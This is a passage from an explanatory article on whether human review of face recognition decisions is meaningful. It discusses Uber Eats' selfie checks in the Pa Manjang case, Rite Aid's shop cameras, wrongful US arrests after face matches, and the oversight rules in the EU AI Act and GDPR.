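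*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection regulator (AEPD), says human oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", so having somebody click "confirm" isn't enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how much humans are involved and at what stage.

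This again requires competence without specifying how well a reviewer must compare faces. The requirement to consider "all the relevant data" may be more useful, because a company that runs selfie checks often holds earlier selfies, login records and device details. A reviewer who sees only two photographs has considered very little of that data.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that there was a human in the loop and found that its reviews were only "a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The court also held that Uber couldn't rely on trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its decisions. But these drivers had lost their accounts over alleged fraud, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes, rather than failed face checks. A court might view a panel that actually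 compares two photographs more favourably.

| Rule | What it asks of the reviewer | Covers a worker's selfie check? | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: two people confirm a match | Competence, training and authority | No | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26: oversight of high-risk systems | The same, plus support from the operator | Only if the check is high-risk as an employment system | From 2 December 2027 |
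| AI Act, Article 4: knowledge of AI | No specific level | Yes | Now |
| GDPR, Article 22: no significant decision by machine alone | Authority and competence to change the decision | Yes, if the consequences are significant | Now |

Article 22 is aimed at decisions made without meaningful human involvement. It gives much less protection to someone whom a human reviewer has failed to recognise.

### Pa Manjang's selfie checks

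Pa Manjang, a black courier in Oxfordshire, thought Uber's software couldn't recognise his face. Uber says its human reviewers made the mistake. The Employment Tribunals judgment *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others*, from a preliminary hearing in May 2022, sets out both accounts.

According to Uber, Manjang completed 43 selfie checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He chose the software for 36 of them and passed every time. He chose human reviewers for the other seven and failed once, on 1 December 2020. Under Uber's procedure, that means at least two of three specialists decided the selfie didn't match his profile photo. Much later, Uber looked at the selfie again and concluded that it was dark but probably showed him.

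One failure in seven human checks looks bad beside none in 36 software checks, but it proves little. If all 43 checks had been equally likely to produce the single failure, the chance of it falling among the seven human ones would have been

7 / 43 ≈ 16%

The software's perfect record is also in dispute. Manjang said the log left out failed attempts, after which the app asked for another selfie. Uber's witness said the check hadn't worked on those occasions, so they didn't count as failures.

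The December error shows how a panel can fail. All three reviewers had the same dark picture, so more opinions couldn't supply the missing detail. They could have asked for a brighter selfie or compared this one with Manjang's earlier selfies that had passed. Uber's description of the process gives two grounds for failing a selfie: it doesn't match the profile photo, or it is a photo of a photo. The description doesn't mention an option for a picture too dark to judge.

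Four days later, Uber asked Manjang to register a substitute, because couriers may send someone else to work if they provide that person's details. If Manjang had taken the selfie himself, he had nobody to register. He didn't name anyone, and the failure stayed on his record.

The second stage came in April 2021. Uber says its systems detected four attempts to log in to Manjang's account at times and places that suggested more than one user. Uber deactivated the account on 30 April. At 9.13 that evening Manjang received an email accusing him of sharing his account, and at 11.56 a message saying he had failed the face check. He replied that the algorithm appeared to be racist. The next morning Uber repeated its decision, citing "continued mismatches", and Manjang asked for a human to look at the photos.

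Uber later conceded that it had given Manjang the wrong reasons. His complaint should have gone to an independent review team, but it went to support staff, who had no access to the face check records. One agent told him that Uber had reviewed his account, but when Uber investigated, it couldn't establish what review, if any, had taken place. Manjang had asked for a human to review his case, and a review by someone who couldn't see the photographs would hardly meet the AEPD's description of meaningful involvement.

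Uber restored the account on 16 September 2021, after 139 days, and didn't tell him. It said it did so because it couldn't confirm the December failure, as the selfie was no longer available for privacy reasons. It later recovered the picture. Uber's explanation suggests that the old failure had helped to keep him locked out, although Uber attributes the deactivation to the logins. Deleting selfies quickly protects a driver's privacy but can destroy the evidence that would clear him. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping a high-risk system's logs wouldn't have been long enough here, even if the rule had applied and the logs had included the picture.

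Uber told Silicon UK (*Ex-Driver Sues Uber Eats Over ‘Racist’ Facial Recognition System*) that automated verification "was not the reason" Manjang lost access, which matches what it told the tribunal. It also said that its checks included "robust human review". That is harder to accept, because at least two reviewers had apparently misjudged the face match and the complaint had gone to the wrong team.

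The strongest criticism is that Manjang had no "clear and effective route to challenge the technology", as Baroness Falkner, who chaired Britain's equality commission, said in BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. She also said he didn't know his account was about to be deactivated. His union, ADCU, accused Uber of using racially biased software and of singling him out for excessive checks. On the union's page, James Farrar of the campaign group Worker Info Exchange says that Uber secretly reinstated Manjang after he filed his case. The tribunal's dates differ slightly. In July Manjang began the conciliation step that precedes a claim, Uber reinstated him on 16 September, and he filed on 28 September.

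Uber asked the tribunal to throw the case out because Manjang had blamed the software for a human decision, but the judge refused. The judge had seen no documentary evidence of the suspicious logins and no record of a failed check that matched the message of 30 April. The judge also let Manjang add the argument that human checks can themselves disadvantage black couriers. His lawyers had asked Uber how it trained its reviewers and what their ethnic backgrounds were, which were sensible questions given how much worse people are at matching faces of other ethnic groups.

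Uber and Manjang settled for an undisclosed sum while the case was still at a preliminary stage, according to *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024). No tribunal decided whether Uber had discriminated against him or why he lost his account.

### Rite Aid's shops

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of repeated shoplifting. The Federation of American Scientists reports that because of bad matches, customers were confronted and sometimes thrown out, and an 11-year-old girl was searched. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that Rite Aid had inadequate safeguards and that there were more false matches in shops serving mainly black and Asian communities. It later banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

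The staff had poor images and too little training, but unlike someone who reviews selfies, they could see the customer in person. Unless the suspect on file was also a child, a glance at the girl should have been enough to dismiss the match. An employee with a doubtful match could also have watched the customer, since entering a shop is not an offence and there was nothing yet to search for.

Better reviewers would have solved only part of the problem, because Rite Aid had put the cameras mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Suppose a chain has ten equally busy shops with cameras and eight of them are in such neighbourhoods. If the software makes false matches at the same rate everywhere, 80% of them will happen in those eight shops. If the rate there is twice as high, the share becomes

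(8 × 2) / (8 × 2 + 2 × 1) ≈ 89%

In this example, software with no racial bias would reduce the share only from 89% to 80%, so the choice of shops matters more than bias in the software.

### Arrests after a face match

By March 2026, the Federation had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a mistaken face match. Most of those arrested were black.

Of the people in the cases described, Christopher Gatlin lost the most time. Police investigating a brutal assault had a grainy photo of a hooded person whose face was partly hidden. A face recognition system proposed Gatlin as a possible match, and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. He spent 17 months in jail, and it took two years to clear his name.

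There were two chances to prevent Gatlin's arrest. Before anyone compared faces, someone could have rejected the photo, because a grainy, half-covered face may well show too little for a comparison, even though the software will still rank candidates from it. Later, whoever approved the arrest could have asked what connected Gatlin to the assault apart from his resemblance to a blurred figure. Comparing the two photographs more carefully would have been a poor substitute for either step.

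In other cases the decisive evidence was something other than the face. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, so an officer who compared it with Woodruff could have ruled her out without any skill at face matching. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She couldn't pay her bills and lost her home. Before arresting her, police could have looked for evidence that she had travelled there.

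According to the Federation, some officers who looked for confirmation of a match made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to agree with the software's result.

Police forces that defend the technology, such as New York's, mostly reply that a match is only a lead, and the Pinellas sheriff's office blames the people who misuse it. The Federation, one of the critics, attributes these harms to both the software and the people who used it, and expects better rules for users to be easier to achieve in the near term than unbiased software. But Manjang's case suggests that rules alone may not be enough. Uber had a panel of three and an independent review team, and his complaint never reached the team.

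Face recognition has also helped the police make arrests. New York made 2,878 arrests with its help in the first five years, and London's Metropolitan Police reported 100 arrests from live cameras, including that of a kidnapping suspect. Dividing the nine wrongful arrests by New York's total would not give a meaningful error rate, because the nine come from the whole United States and the 2,878 from one city.

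Even a national total of arrests wouldn't give us an error rate, because a wrongful arrest is counted only if the person is cleared, somebody discovers that face recognition was involved, and the story becomes public. Nine known cases would imply about 90 wrongful arrests if one in ten is counted, or about 900 if one in 100 is.

The successes of human review are even harder to count. When an officer decides that a candidate is the wrong person, there is no arrest and usually no news story. The nine published cases could have occurred whether reviewers caught nine wrong matches or 9,000, so they don't show whether human review usually works. To find out, police would have to log every candidate that a reviewer rejected, along with the ones they pursued. The AI Act will require European forces to record each search of recorded images in the relevant police file and to report on their use of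 such systems every year. But those reports may combine many deployments into one total, and Article 26 doesn't specifically require them to include rejected candidates.
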